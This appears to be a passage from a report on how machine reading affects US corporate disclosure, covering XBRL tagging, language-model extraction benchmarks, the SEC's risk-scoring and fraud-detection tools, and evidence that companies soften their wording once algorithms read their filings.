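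But the effect of tagging is also harder to isolate in the later studies, because nearly every US company had started tagging by 2011 and almost no untagged companies remained for comparison. Computing also became cheaper and trading more automated over the same years, so a simple comparison of 2008 with 2015 would mix the effects of those changes with the effect of tagging.

### Errors and costs

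In one early count, about 1 percent of tags had errors, most of them easy to fix, such as a misplaced minus sign. At that rate, a 10-K with 1,840 tagged numbers would contain about 18 errors. Free checking rules now catch some of these before a company files, for example by flagging a negative value for an item that can't be negative. A rule like this can't detect a reasonable-looking number with the wrong tag. SEC staff still write to companies about their tagging, and in 2023 they published a sample letter showing the kinds of problems they raise.

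Even the largest companies' data has gaps. *FinVerBench* started with 50 companies from the S&P 500 and dropped seven because they used non-standard tags or lacked items the test needed. Most of those with non-standard tags were financial holding companies. Some gaps are legitimate, because a bank has no cost of goods sold, but a researcher who leaves such companies out can't say much about banks.

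Estimates of what companies pay for tagging vary widely. In a 2018 survey of 1,032 smaller companies by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the median company paid $2,500 a year to have an outside firm do all its tagging, and small companies' costs had fallen 45 percent between 2014 and 2017. In a survey of 139 companies, mostly listed on Nasdaq, the median was $7,500 per quarterly report, or $22,500 for the year's three quarterly reports, not counting the annual 10-K. The second survey included more large companies with longer accounts, which may explain much of the gap.

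Estimates of staff time also differ. The SEC assumes that each filing takes 53 hours of a company's own time, while XBRL US, which has an interest in a low figure, found about 22 hours in a survey of 26 companies. Either figure is small for a large company. A very small one might reasonably ask who reads its tags, since it pays for the tagging while investors and regulators get most of the benefit.

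Use of tagged data has clearly grown since the 2012 survey, though it is hard to measure because many people get the data through a vendor. Staff at the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, have used the data in more than 200 research projects. SEC staff also use it to look for risky filings.

### Tagging words as well as numbers

The SEC has gradually extended tagging beyond financial statements. Companies now tag their descriptions of how they manage cybersecurity risk, their insider trading policies and their rules for recovering wrongly paid bonuses. For cybersecurity, a company marks the relevant passages and attaches true-or-false answers to questions such as whether it hires outside experts to assess its defences. A program can therefore list every company that answered "false" to a question without interpreting the text.

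These tags mainly help readers find and sort disclosures. A company with weak defences can truthfully tag the statement that it has hired an assessor, and the tag won't show what the assessor found. The risk factors and MD&A in an ordinary company's 10-K, which most of the text studies used, still have no such tags, so researchers have to find where each section begins and ends and decide what it covers.

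### The Financial Data Transparency Act

Tagged data from different regulators is often difficult to combine because agencies identify the same company in different ways. During the 2008 financial crisis, this made it hard to add up how much other institutions stood to lose if one failed. The Financial Data Transparency Act of December 2022 required federal financial regulators to agree on common data standards.

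Nine agencies published a joint rule in June 2026 that took effect on October 1. According to the Data Foundation's *FACT SHEET* (2026), the rule sets seven common identifiers, including a 20-character code for each company or other legal entity, and standard ways to write dates and currencies. It specifies the properties a data format should have but doesn't require XBRL or any other format. It also doesn't create a shared dictionary of tags, so two agencies could use the same code for a company and still define its "loans" differently. The Data Foundation, which lobbied for the Act, regards this as a serious gap.

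The rule has not yet changed what companies file. The SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026) states that reporting requirements will stay the same until the agencies take further action, and as of June none of them had proposed its own rule. *SEC's Sanchez signals flexibility, phase-in options for FDTA rules* (Devitt, 2026) reported that final standards for municipal bonds, whose issuers include many small towns, were "still years away" in September. Public companies already tag their accounts, so they will probably notice less difference than towns will.

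### Do language models make tags unnecessary?

Language models can read a 10-K and find details that nobody put in a database, so it may seem pointless for companies to pay for tags. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (Liu, Cheng and Lai, 2026) presents a system that reads how companies divide their results by product and region. Adobe's 10-K for 2024, for example, splits its Digital Media business into Creative Cloud and Document Cloud, a level of detail that commercial databases typically omit. A widely used database also had no segment data for the pipeline company Kinder Morgan in 2017, although the company's 10-K reported them.

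These examples show the limits of commercial databases more than the limits of tags, because a company can tag a detail that a vendor later drops. But Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found tagged values that did not match the filings. A model that reads the filing directly avoids those errors but may make others.

Nandula measured such errors by using companies' tags as the answer key. The test had 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings from 45 large companies. For each question, a model received three pages and had to give the number, its page and an exact quotation containing the number. For 125 questions, the answer wasn't on the pages and the model had to report that. A separate program checked that the quotation was genuine and contained the number.

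The best of ten small open models answered 84.5 percent of the answerable questions correctly, and the worst about 17 percent. The more worrying errors were wrong answers that passed every check. When the models answered without a second attempt or extended reasoning, 57 percent of these errors had the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions. Another 30 percent were figures from the right line but the wrong column. In the Bank of America example, a model quoted the correct line but answered −2,874, which was probably the figure for the same months of 2026. A tag records the scale and period, so a program that reads it doesn't have to infer them.

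These errors matter more for some models than for others. By a rough calculation from Nandula's figures, about 5 percent of the most accurate model's checked answers to answerable questions were wrong. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share was almost a quarter, even after it had a second chance to fix answers that failed the check. Some retries made things worse because the model found a genuine line containing its wrong number.

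All ten models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably make far fewer mistakes. The same caution applies to the results of Wang, Qian and colleagues, who tested models from 2025 or earlier and asked them to choose the tags themselves. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, found 84 percent of the numbers that needed tags but, in a separate test, chose the right tag for only 19 percent of the numbers. This was partly because its search tool included the right tag among the 200 candidates only about a third of the time. But even when the researchers made sure the right tag was on the list, the model chose it only 21 percent of the time.

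Tags can also make language models more reliable. The SEC cites a 2025 study in which errors of scale almost disappeared when a model received XBRL data instead of an ordinary web page. XBRL International's *The SEC tots up the value of tagged data* argues that tags therefore become more valuable as AI improves. The organization maintains the format, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A model that no longer misreads tables would gain less from tags. Even then, looking up a tag would be cheaper than having a model read the filing, and would give the same answer every time.

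### A fixed list of risks

Programs that read better still need a shared dictionary. A language model that chooses its own labels when sorting risk factors may call one company's problem "currency fluctuation risk" and another's "foreign exchange exposure", and a program that counts labels will treat them as different risks. Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* by fitting the risks into 140 fixed categories.

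The system has three steps. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reads Item 1A and lists each risk with a supporting quotation. A second model picks the category whose description is closest in meaning to the quotation. A language model then scores the match from 1 to 5, and the system keeps only matches that score 4 or 5. From the 2024 10-Ks of the S&P 500 companies, it produced 16,615 possible matches and kept 10,688, or about 21 per company. Nearly a third of the possible matches scored 1 or 2, so without the final step the data would have contained many errors.

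Some errors came from the category descriptions. The description for drug and device approvals named only one regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration, so the scoring model rejected risks about European approvals as a poor fit. An AI agent found the problem and rewrote the description to cover other countries' regulators. People who write tag dictionaries face the same difficulty, because a badly worded definition causes errors even when someone applies it carefully.

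Dolphin and colleagues checked whether companies in the same industry had similar risks, but did not compare the results with labels made by people. Pairs of companies from the same industry averaged 0.254 on a similarity score that gave more weight to rare risks, while other pairs averaged 0.156. The difference shows that the categories capture something real, but a system that missed half of all risks could pass the same test.

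The system seems to miss some disclosures. It found interest rate risk at only 10 of the 12 banks in the sample (83 percent), yet a large bank's 10-K is very unlikely to omit the subject. The strict final step may have thrown out valid matches along with bad ones, which would be acceptable for comparing industries but not for deciding that a particular company had failed to disclose a risk.

Companies could instead tag their own risk factors, as they already tag their accounts. The SEC could then question a company about a missing tag, whereas it can't sensibly question a company about a mistake made by someone else's model. But companies would have a reason to choose the mildest category. A regulator with both the companies' tags and a model's labels could start with the filings where the two differ.

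## What the SEC itself has done with machine reading

The SEC began using software to analyze the text of filings soon after the 2008 financial crisis. Most public information about its tools comes from its own officials, who have given few figures, and outsiders have rarely had the data to check their accounts. The most detailed account is a speech by Bauguess (2017), *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks*. Scott Bauguess was then the agency's acting chief economist and ran its research arm, the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis.

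### A word count that came too late

In one of the first tests, SEC staff examined whether company filings had contained early signs of the 2008 financial crisis. They chose credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay its debts, because these had caused enormous losses that year. They then counted how often companies mentioned the swaps and looked for a rise before the crisis.

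In 1998, three banks became the first companies to mention credit default swaps in their 10-Ks. By 2004 more than 100 companies had done so, but the big increase came only in 2009, when the crisis was well under way. Articles on the subject in major news outlets increased tenfold in 2008, only a year earlier. Bauguess called the test crude and admitted that it "didn't work exactly as intended".

Thousands of companies file 10-Ks, and plenty of financial products spread this fast without causing a crisis, so the growth from three companies to over 100 was not a warning in itself. A count also can't show whether a bank had bought this protection or sold it, which was decisive in 2008.

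Bauguess's broader point was that even if the mentions had surged in 2006, someone would have had to think of counting them. The staff knew which term to search for only because the crisis had already happened.

The SEC therefore moved on to topic models, which need no search terms. In one experiment, staff used them to sort tips and complaints from the public by theme. The study of misreporting companies by Hoberg and Lewis, described earlier, dates from the same period, during part of which Lewis was the SEC's chief economist. Topic models can show that companies are writing more about a subject nobody had listed, but a person still has to recognize which of dozens of subjects is the dangerous one.

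### Scoring investment advisers

By 2017 the SEC was using a more elaborate system on the filings of investment advisers, firms that manage clients' money or advise clients on investing it. The agency oversees about 15,900 of these firms, far more than it can examine in a year.

The system works in two stages. The first uses no labels and picks out advisers whose filings are unusual. A topic model breaks each adviser's filings into themes, and a count of negative financial words, for which Bauguess cites Loughran and McDonald, measures the filings' tone. In the second stage, a classifier combines those results with the outcomes of past examinations and learns which oddities tended to go with real problems. For example, the first stage might show that an adviser writes far more than its peers about its side businesses, and the second might show that examiners had often found violations at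 advisers like that.

When SEC staff tested the system on past data, it was "five times better than random" at finding language that could merit a referral to the enforcement division. Bauguess did not say how many advisers that was. If 2 percent of advisers deserved a referral, nine of every ten the system flagged would still be false alarms. The academic detectors performed similarly. The full model that Brown and colleagues tested was about four and a half times better than random. Bauguess did not say whether the SEC's test excluded advisers its staff already knew were a problem. Including them can inflate the result, as it did in some of the academic tests.

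He acknowledged that a high score often has an innocent explanation and said experts therefore review the results before anyone acts on them. The SEC uses the scores to help decide whom to examine first.

The classifier learns from examinations the SEC chose to carry out. If its scores then guide the next round, the new training data will come mainly from the kinds of adviser it already ranks as risky. It is then unlikely to learn to recognize a new type of misconduct unless examiners also visit some randomly chosen advisers.

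Examiners can also lose sight of risk when no software is involved. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) reports that an earlier review found that the metrics for planning examinations of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities, focused too much on numerical targets.

The SEC has cited more concrete results from trading records than from text. *SEC Economist Comments on New Technologies Used by the Commission* (Fabens and Moloney, 2017) cites at least nine insider trading cases that began with analysis of trading data. Bauguess named no case that began with a program reading a filing.

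### The Accounting Quality Model

The SEC's best-known tool for company accounts is the Accounting Quality Model, which Lewis (2012) presented in *Risk Modeling at the SEC* while he was chief economist. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Developing “Accounting Quality Model”* quotes him as saying the model was meant to assess how far a company's financial statements "appear anomalous" compared with those of its peers.

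Lewis referred to the Jones model, which accounting researchers have used since the early 1990s to estimate how large a company's accruals should be. In its standard form it is

accruals / A = a × (1 / A) + b × (change in revenue / A) + c × (property and equipment / A) + e

A is the company's total assets at the start of the year. Researchers estimate a, b and c from other companies' data, usually in the same industry. Revenue is in the formula because a growing company is normally owed more by its customers. Property and equipment are there because they lose value each year, which reduces profit without any cash leaving the company. The remainder, e, is the part of the accruals that the other terms don't explain. Researchers call it "discretionary" and treat it as a possible sign that managers chose flattering estimates.

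Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets, and the formula predicts accruals of 2 percent of assets but the company reports 7 percent. Its growth and equipment don't explain $50 million of its profit. The managers may have invented sales, or a large customer may have paid in January instead of December. CFA Institute (2013) warned that such methods are prone to false positives because companies can have legitimate reasons for large accruals. Lewis also said that managing earnings, as he defined it, was not necessarily fraud.

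The model runs on companies' XBRL data. The Journal of Accountancy reported that a deviation might lead only to a comment letter. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC’s renewed focus on accounting fraud* reports that two enforcement groups set up to look for accounting fraud also used the model and its successor, the Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment program (CIRA). By 2016, staff could use CIRA to compare a company with others and spot unusual patterns in its accounts (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016).

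It is unclear whether either tool finds much fraud. The SEC does not appear to have published how many companies the tools flagged or how many of those had misreported. Lawyers who advise companies had an incentive to take the tools seriously, yet Vedder Price's *SEC Enforcement Moves Toward Automatic Detection of Possible Accounting Fraud* concluded that the model had "yet to fully revolutionize" fraud detection, as early publicity had suggested it would.

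### The missing fours

The SEC's earnings-per-share initiative has produced named cases, and it relates to a pattern that outside researchers found independently. Earnings per share are a company's profit divided by its number of shares, which companies report to the nearest cent. A company with 100 million shares and a profit of $24.4 million has earned 24.4 cents a share, which it reports as 24. If it can find another $100,000, it has earned 24.5 cents and can report 25. If analysts had forecast 25 cents, that 0.4 percent increase in profit lets the company meet the forecast instead of missing it.

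When earnings per share are calculated to a tenth of a cent, a figure ending in four needs the smallest increase to round up to the next cent. If managers are nudging earnings up to get that extra cent, fours should be scarce. *Quadrophobia* (Malenko, Grundfest and Shen, 2023; first version 2009) found fewer fours than expected. Companies with a history of avoiding fours were also more likely to correct their accounts later, face SEC enforcement, and be sued by shareholders.

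The pattern still doesn't prove misconduct. Each digit should appear about a tenth of the time, so an honest company has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of going 20 quarters without a four. Among 5,000 honest companies, about 600 would do so over those five years. To prove misconduct, an investigator has to find the entry in the company's books that changed the figure.

The SEC announced its first cases from the initiative in September 2020, saying that it had used data analytics to look for signs of earnings management. By early 2023 it had settled with five companies:

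| Company | Date | Penalty | What the SEC alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (flooring) | September 2020 | $5 million | Unsupported changes to bonus and share-based pay expenses |
| Fulton Financial (banking) | September 2020 | $1.5 million | Inaccurate disclosure about an allowance on mortgage servicing rights |
| Healthcare Services Group (housekeeping for care homes) | August 2021 | $6 million | Late recording of losses from settling employees' lawsuits |
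| Rollins (pest control) | April 2022 | $8 million | Unsupported cuts to reserves |
| Gentex (car mirrors) | February 2023 | $4 million | Faulty accounting for employee bonuses |

The penalties total $24.5 million, and the companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. Some executives also paid smaller penalties. Rollins fits the academic pattern best because, according to the SEC, it cut its reserves enough to round its earnings up to the analysts' forecast.

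The SEC has not published the test it uses, so outsiders can't tell how much it relies on missing fours, or how many companies it investigated before it arrived at these five. Still, the initiative had an advantage over the search for credit default swaps, because investigators knew in advance what managers wanted to achieve, which figure they would need to change, and roughly what trace that would leave.

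Recent enforcement figures can't show whether such tools are improving. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counted 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025. That was 68 percent fewer than in 2024 and a fifth of the average for the previous eight years. The enforcement director at the time said she cared more about the quality of investigations than about "chasing numbers".

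### Comment letters and the companies that don't get one

SEC staff review every company under the three-year rule, though most will never face an enforcement case. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also lists factors the agency must weigh when it decides which companies to review more often, including a material correction to past accounts, an unusually volatile share price and a high market value.

Reviewers write to a company when an answer could matter to investors. The SEC Office of Inspector General reports that their most frequent subjects in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 included the MD&A and financial measures that depart from standard accounting rules. The correspondence can last for months. Radical Compliance's *Report Warns on SEC Disclosure Reviews* says companies often just agree to change the disclosure so that the SEC will stop asking.

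The SEC publishes the letters and replies at least 20 business days after a review ends. Other companies can then see what the staff objected to and fix the same problems in their own filings before the staff raises them.

In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) tested whether this happens. They measured how much companies that had received no letter revised their risk factors the following year. These companies made larger revisions, and added text more specific to themselves, when the SEC had questioned the risk factors of their industry's leader, a close rival or a large number of their peers.

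A new danger to a whole industry could produce the same pattern by prompting the SEC to question the leader and the other companies to rewrite their disclosures. But the increase in specificity is encouraging, because companies that only wanted protection could have copied the leader's new paragraph.

If the effect is real, a small staff can influence many more companies than it writes to, and a letter to an industry leader is more useful than one to a company nobody watches. But Juarez (2025) reports in *Fewer Comment Letters, Sharper Focus* that the number of letters fell in 2025, so the staff's influence may be shrinking.

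### What the auditors found

Two government watchdogs have examined how SEC staff choose and review filings. Neither tested the accuracy of a risk model, but their findings are relevant to whether such a test is possible.

The SEC's inspector general found that only one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded why it had chosen a company for an extra review. The internal guidance on these choices had been a draft since 2017 and covered only one of the law's six factors, market value. Staff had documented what they decided to check in only about 40 percent of a sample of 43 annual report reviews. Experienced managers may well have chosen sensibly, but without recorded reasons, nobody can compare their choices with a program's or train a program on them.

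The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found a similar gap in supervision. It reported in *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that the SEC had no documented controls for supervisors to check how staff carried out filing reviews. Each review normally has a second reader, but this is usually not a supervisor, and the manual doesn't fully explain the second reader's responsibilities. SEC officials replied that supervisors can't approve every step when each accountant reviews an average of 35 annual reports a year. The GAO suggested that supervisors check a sample or concentrate on the riskier reviews. The SEC agreed to adopt documented controls.

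In 2022, a contractor recommended using machine learning in these reviews for assigning filings to staff, screening repeat registration statements and documenting reviews. By June 2025, the SEC had taken some steps but was still considering many of the recommendations.

When the inspector general surveyed the staff, only 24 of the 109 who answered thought the filing process could be automated even in part. But when asked to explain, 49 of 91 gave examples of tasks that could be automated, such as searching SEC systems for relevant information or calculating financial ratios. They apparently objected to software making the judgments but were much more willing to let it do the preparation.

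The SEC's inspector general has also audited the separate office that reviews investment funds' disclosures. The audit report, *Opportunities Exist to Strengthen Investment Management's Disclosure Review Program*, recommends that the office bring its procedures closer to the three-year requirement and write down how it makes certain decisions.

### The AI Task Force

On August 1, 2025, the SEC launched an AI Task Force to spread the use of AI through the agency. It named Valerie Szczepanik, a lawyer who had led its work on financial technology, as chief AI officer and head of the task force (SEC, 2025). The SEC has since replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website. By October 2026, its *Super Intelligence at the SEC* page (2024, since updated) referred to an SI Task Force and a Chief Super Intelligence Officer, but described their duties in almost the same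 way as before. Not every office has adopted the new term. *SEC Renames Three DERA Offices* (2026) reports that the data science group became the Office of Advanced Analytics and Artificial Intelligence in May 2026.

The SEC's chairman listed the intended uses in a March 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (Atkins, 2026). They include choosing whom to examine, detecting fraud, reviewing disclosures faster, and handling the public's responses to proposed rules. Atkins gave no results for any of them. The agency has described the last use in more detail. Slides by Gerig on the SEC's data mention software that summarizes "comment letters", which here means the public's letters about proposed rules, not the letters that staff send to companies.

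In September 2025, SEC staff could already use several large language models through secure internal systems, according to Szczepanik (2025), in *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan*. Szczepanik was still drafting an agency-wide framework for managing the risks, and the SEC had not yet worked out how to document that its divisions were following the required safeguards. She also noted that the agency may not have access to the code or internal weights of commercial systems. Without that access, staff would have to rerun their tests to find out whether a vendor's update had changed a model's verdict on the same 10-K.

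Consultants at Cornerstone Research see the greatest immediate benefit of AI in sorting the more than 45,000 tips and complaints that the SEC receives each year. Writing in Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026), they suggest that a language model could rank tips by how specific and verifiable they are, and group those that mention the same people. They also warn that high error rates could overwhelm investigators with false leads, or give them false confidence that nothing is wrong. One advantage of starting with a tip rather than a filing is that the tip may contain facts that the company has kept out of its documents.

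The SEC is adopting these tools while its workforce shrinks. It had more than 5,000 employees in 2024, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*. By the end of March 2026 it had the equivalent of 3,950 full-time staff, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Division Overseeing Private Credit Firms Lost 24% of Staff* (2026) reported that the division overseeing investment funds and advisers lost 24 percent of its staff in fiscal year 2025. The agency's budget request for 2027 is 11 percent lower than for 2026, although it includes some new hires.

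SEC officials told the SEC Office of Inspector General that they could still do their oversight work, but conceded that skill gaps might take time to show. A lawyer quoted by Holland & Knight (2026) questioned how far AI could replace experienced staff. Her doubt is reasonable for the tools described here, because they all produce lists that an expert has to check. If the lists grow while the number of experts falls, the checks will become slower or less thorough.

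In the same March speech, Atkins said that an algorithm's detection of possible misconduct cannot be "the sole basis of an SEC enforcement action". He argued that due process requires human judgment, and that an algorithm can find a pattern but can't weigh credibility or assess intent. Bauguess had said almost the same thing in 2017, when the technology was much less capable, and added that the SEC would still need corroboration such as documents or witness testimony.

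Both men stated this principle in speeches, however, and began with the usual disclaimer that they were speaking for themselves. The principle also covers only the last step. An algorithm's score can help decide which adviser the SEC examines or which 10-K it reads more closely, and the people affected may never learn that a score played a part, because the SEC keeps most of its selection criteria secret.

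## Studies of how companies write when machines read

Anyone can look up the Loughran-McDonald word list, including the companies whose filings it scores. Suppose an invented company drafts this sentence for its 10-K:

"Sales declined after the closure of our Dayton plant, and we terminated 200 employees."

Three of the 14 words ("declined", "closure" and "terminated") are on the negative list, a rate of 21 percent. An adviser runs the draft through a program, and the company files this instead:

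"Sales were lower after we ended production at our Dayton plant, and our workforce is now 200 people smaller."

The rate is now zero. A person reading the new sentence learns the same facts, but a program that counts negative words will score the filing as more positive.

A measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim at it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Counting negative words was informative because companies with bad news used them without thinking about the count. Training a classifier on old filings doesn't help, because the companies that wrote them weren't yet trying to get past a classifier. The same thing can happen with any document that programs score regularly, including AI developers' safety reports.

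Loughran and McDonald kept their word list long partly to make the words on it harder for managers to avoid. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested whether managers avoided those words anyway.

### Finding the machine readers

The SEC's logs record the internet address and time of each request for a filing on EDGAR from 2003 to June 2017. Cao and colleagues classified an address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in one day, and they also included programs that the logs marked as web crawlers. They counted the downloads of each 10-K and quarterly report in the week after it was filed. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, or from 39 to 78 percent of all downloads.

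A program that downloads a filing may store it without analyzing it, so these counts are an upper limit on machine reading. But five of the ten heaviest machine downloaders were hedge funds known for trading by computer, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. Investors also traded sooner after a filing appeared if machines usually downloaded that company's filings often.

The researchers estimated how many machine readers a company could expect by averaging the machine downloads of its filings over the previous four quarters and taking the logarithm. One standard deviation on this scale is roughly a sixfold difference in downloads. Slides by Cao and colleagues list Campbell Soup, Tyson Foods and Clorox among the companies with the most machine downloads in 2016. Machine downloads were an unusually small share of the total for Apple and Alphabet, presumably because so many people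 read their filings too.

Two other measures don't depend on the logs. The first is the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised jobs in AI. The second is the supply of information technology graduates in the states where the company's investors have their headquarters. This second measure is useful because most of those investors chose their locations long before AI mattered, and a company's writing style can't have influenced that choice.

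### Cleaner tables

Cao and colleagues first looked at formatting. They scored each filing on five features:

- how easily a program can separate the tables from the text
- how easily it can extract the numbers
- whether the tables have clear headings and dividers
- whether the filing contains everything needed, without relying on outside exhibits
- how much of it uses standard characters

They put the five scores on a common scale and averaged them. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviation increase in this readability score. Other downloads made no measurable difference. The two alternative measures gave smaller effects in the same direction, 0.04 for AI-equipped investors and 0.12 for the supply of graduates.

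The phase-in of XBRL tagging may explain some of the improvement, but it can't explain most of it, because average readability rose fastest before tagging began.

This kind of adaptation is harmless. A table with clear column headings contains the same figures as a messy one, and fewer programs will misread them. Regulators encourage it. Alois (2026) reported in *SEC And AI* that the SEC had scheduled a roundtable for November 9, 2026, on "machine-understandable data" and how to support its use. Some people may still lose out, since bid-ask spreads widened more after filings with many expected machine readers, as they had in the early study of tagging. But spreads did not widen significantly more after filings with better formatting, so the cause seems to be the machine readers rather than the formatting.

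Wording can also change for reasons unrelated to evasion. Bramwell (2026), in *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*, reported that President Trump said the SEC would make his preferred name for artificial intelligence compulsory. If companies adopted the new term in their filings, results from a program that searched only for the old one would wrongly suggest that they had lost interest in the technology.

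### Softer words

The main test uses the 2011 publication of the Loughran-McDonald list of negative words, which gave programs an alternative to the older Harvard list. If companies were writing for programs that used the new list, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding its words after 2011, with no similar change in their use of Harvard words.

Cao and colleagues compared filings from before 2011 with those from 2012 to 2016, controlling for company size, profitability and other characteristics, and for anything that affected all companies in a given year. After 2011, a one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with an additional fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of Loughran-McDonald negative words. The average share was 1.63 percent, so a 30,000-word filing would have about 30 fewer negative words out of 490.

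Use of Harvard words did not fall. In the version of the test that compares each company with itself, it rose by a little over half as much as the use of Loughran-McDonald words fell. Some companies may have replaced Loughran-McDonald words with synonyms that appear only on the Harvard list.

Some words found only on the new list became rarer across all filings, including "restatement", "misstatement", "declined", "alleged" and "omitted". Their use fell by 10 to 35 percent. An investigator would particularly want to find some of these words.

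### How convincing the 2011 test is

Nobody observed a company consulting the list. The closest evidence is an anecdote that Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment company Man Group, was coached to avoid words and phrases that trading programs might pick up.

The starting date is also imprecise, because Loughran and McDonald had posted their paper online in 2009. This is a minor problem, since other researchers had cited it only ten times before 2011, and any companies that adapted early would have made the measured change smaller.

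The recovery from the 2008 financial crisis is harder to rule out as an explanation. Companies had less bad news to report after 2011, and those with many machine readers tend to be large and heavily traded, so they may have recovered differently. The Harvard list is a poor check on this because most of its hits are words such as "tax" and "costs", which companies use in good years and bad. A real fall in bad news would reduce the Loughran-McDonald count much more than the Harvard count, even if no company knew about either list.

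Cao and colleagues' result held when they controlled for restatements, restructurings and the forced departure of chief executives, although companies have many other kinds of bad news. They also compared the third of filings with the most expected machine downloads with the third that had the fewest. The gap between the two lists moved in the same way in both groups through the crisis and until 2011, then diverged. If large companies' fortunes explained the result, the groups should have diverged somewhat in 2008 or 2009. So companies probably did adapt, but the recovery could still explain part of the estimated effect.

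Differences between companies also fit the explanation. Companies that were about to raise a lot of money from investors or lenders had the most to gain from a good score, and they cut negative words more. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less.

The researchers repeated the exercise with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that takes word order into account. They used a financial version, FinBERT, to measure the share of negative sentences in MD&As from 2016 to 2019, excluding 2018. The share fell more at companies with AI-equipped investors. This evidence is much weaker because it covers only one year after the release. The paper introducing this version of FinBERT dates from 2020, so companies were presumably not testing their 2019 drafts on it. The companies may have used similar tools or just written more positively.

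Another test used recordings of 43,462 calls with investors. Managers of companies with more expected machine readers sounded more positive to voice-analysis software, by 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in downloads. The link remained when the researchers allowed for how far earnings had beaten forecasts. But this test has no before-and-after comparison, so it can't show that managers changed how they spoke.

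### When a language model writes the filing

Companies can now use a language model to do the rewording. The chipmaker ON Semiconductor drafts large parts of its financial reports with generative AI, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise was testing its own system for first drafts, according to an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article cited in KJK's *AI in the Financial System* (2026).

Two examples can't show how common the practice is. Even audit committees, the directors who oversee companies' accounts, may not know. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, told KPMG in *Q&A Kurt Hohl SEC Chief Accountant* that these committees were asking how their own companies used AI in financial reporting.

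Whether models make filings more alike probably depends on what companies ask them to do. If hundreds of companies ask the same few models for a paragraph on cyberattacks, many will get similar paragraphs, and boilerplate scores will rise. If a company asks for a standard warning in new wording, the result may share no four-word phrase with other filings, and its score will fall even though the warning is just as generic. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) cites a related concern that AI may change who writes these texts and how reliable they are.

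Measures of year-over-year change are at greater risk. They rest on the assumption that someone had a reason for each edit, but a model can rewrite an entire section in seconds. In the earlier example, changing "may experience" to "have experienced" admitted system failures and gave a cosine similarity of 0.71. A model might instead turn "We may experience failures of our systems" into "Outages could affect the technology on which we rely", which gives investors no new information. The two sentences share only the word "we", so their similarity is 1 / (√7 × √9), or 0.13, which makes the empty rewrite look like a far bigger change than the admission.

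A company with something to hide could have a language model rewrite the whole section in the year it changes one important sentence, or have the model stay as close as possible to last year's wording. In either case, the similarity score would mostly reflect the instructions given to the model. A reviewer could still use a language model to compare what the two versions mean, if that model is good enough to find the one sentence that matters.

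The SEC has so far dealt with AI drafting as a question of responsibility. According to Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, its staff preferred reminders to detailed rules because the technology was changing so quickly. On December 3, 2026, Hohl issued a statement on the responsible use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting. A Chinese news summary, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), gives its main points. Managers remain responsible for accurate accounts and effective internal controls, and can't transfer that responsibility to a technology supplier. They should increase human review where they haven't fully established that a system is reliable. They may gradually stop checking every output as it appears, but must keep human oversight. Hohl described over-reliance on AI tools as a failure of human accountability.

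This gives a company no excuse if its model invents a figure. It does much less to stop a model from describing real events in the mildest accurate words, because managers can take full responsibility for that wording.

### What a regulator can do

The obvious defence is to keep the measure secret, as the SEC already does with most of its selection criteria. The 2011 test doesn't show that secrecy works, because the Harvard list was public too. Companies seem to have avoided the words they thought programs were counting, whether or not other lists were available. They could try to infer a secret measure from the comment letters the SEC publishes. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the measure is any good.

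A regulator could change its measures instead. The BERT result suggests that companies adapt again when a new tool appears, perhaps within a year or so, but this is the weakest of the findings. Each change also breaks the comparison with earlier years. To avoid this, the regulator could keep an old score to follow trends and use a newer one to choose which filings to read.

Using several measures at once helps only if companies can't satisfy them all with the same edits. After 2011, companies with many machine readers also used fewer of the legal, uncertain, strong and weak words in Loughran and McDonald's other lists, which were in the same paper, so anyone who had it could avoid them all. The fall in legal words was, if anything, larger than the fall in negative ones.

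Companies should find it harder to game a measure of substance by swapping in synonyms. Jaworski and Sutton had a language model rate passages about AI in British annual reports from 1 to 3. A passage gets the top rating only if it describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with EU law by a certain date. A company could still pad its report with trivial details or make a false claim, but somebody could check a claim as specific as the £5 million one.

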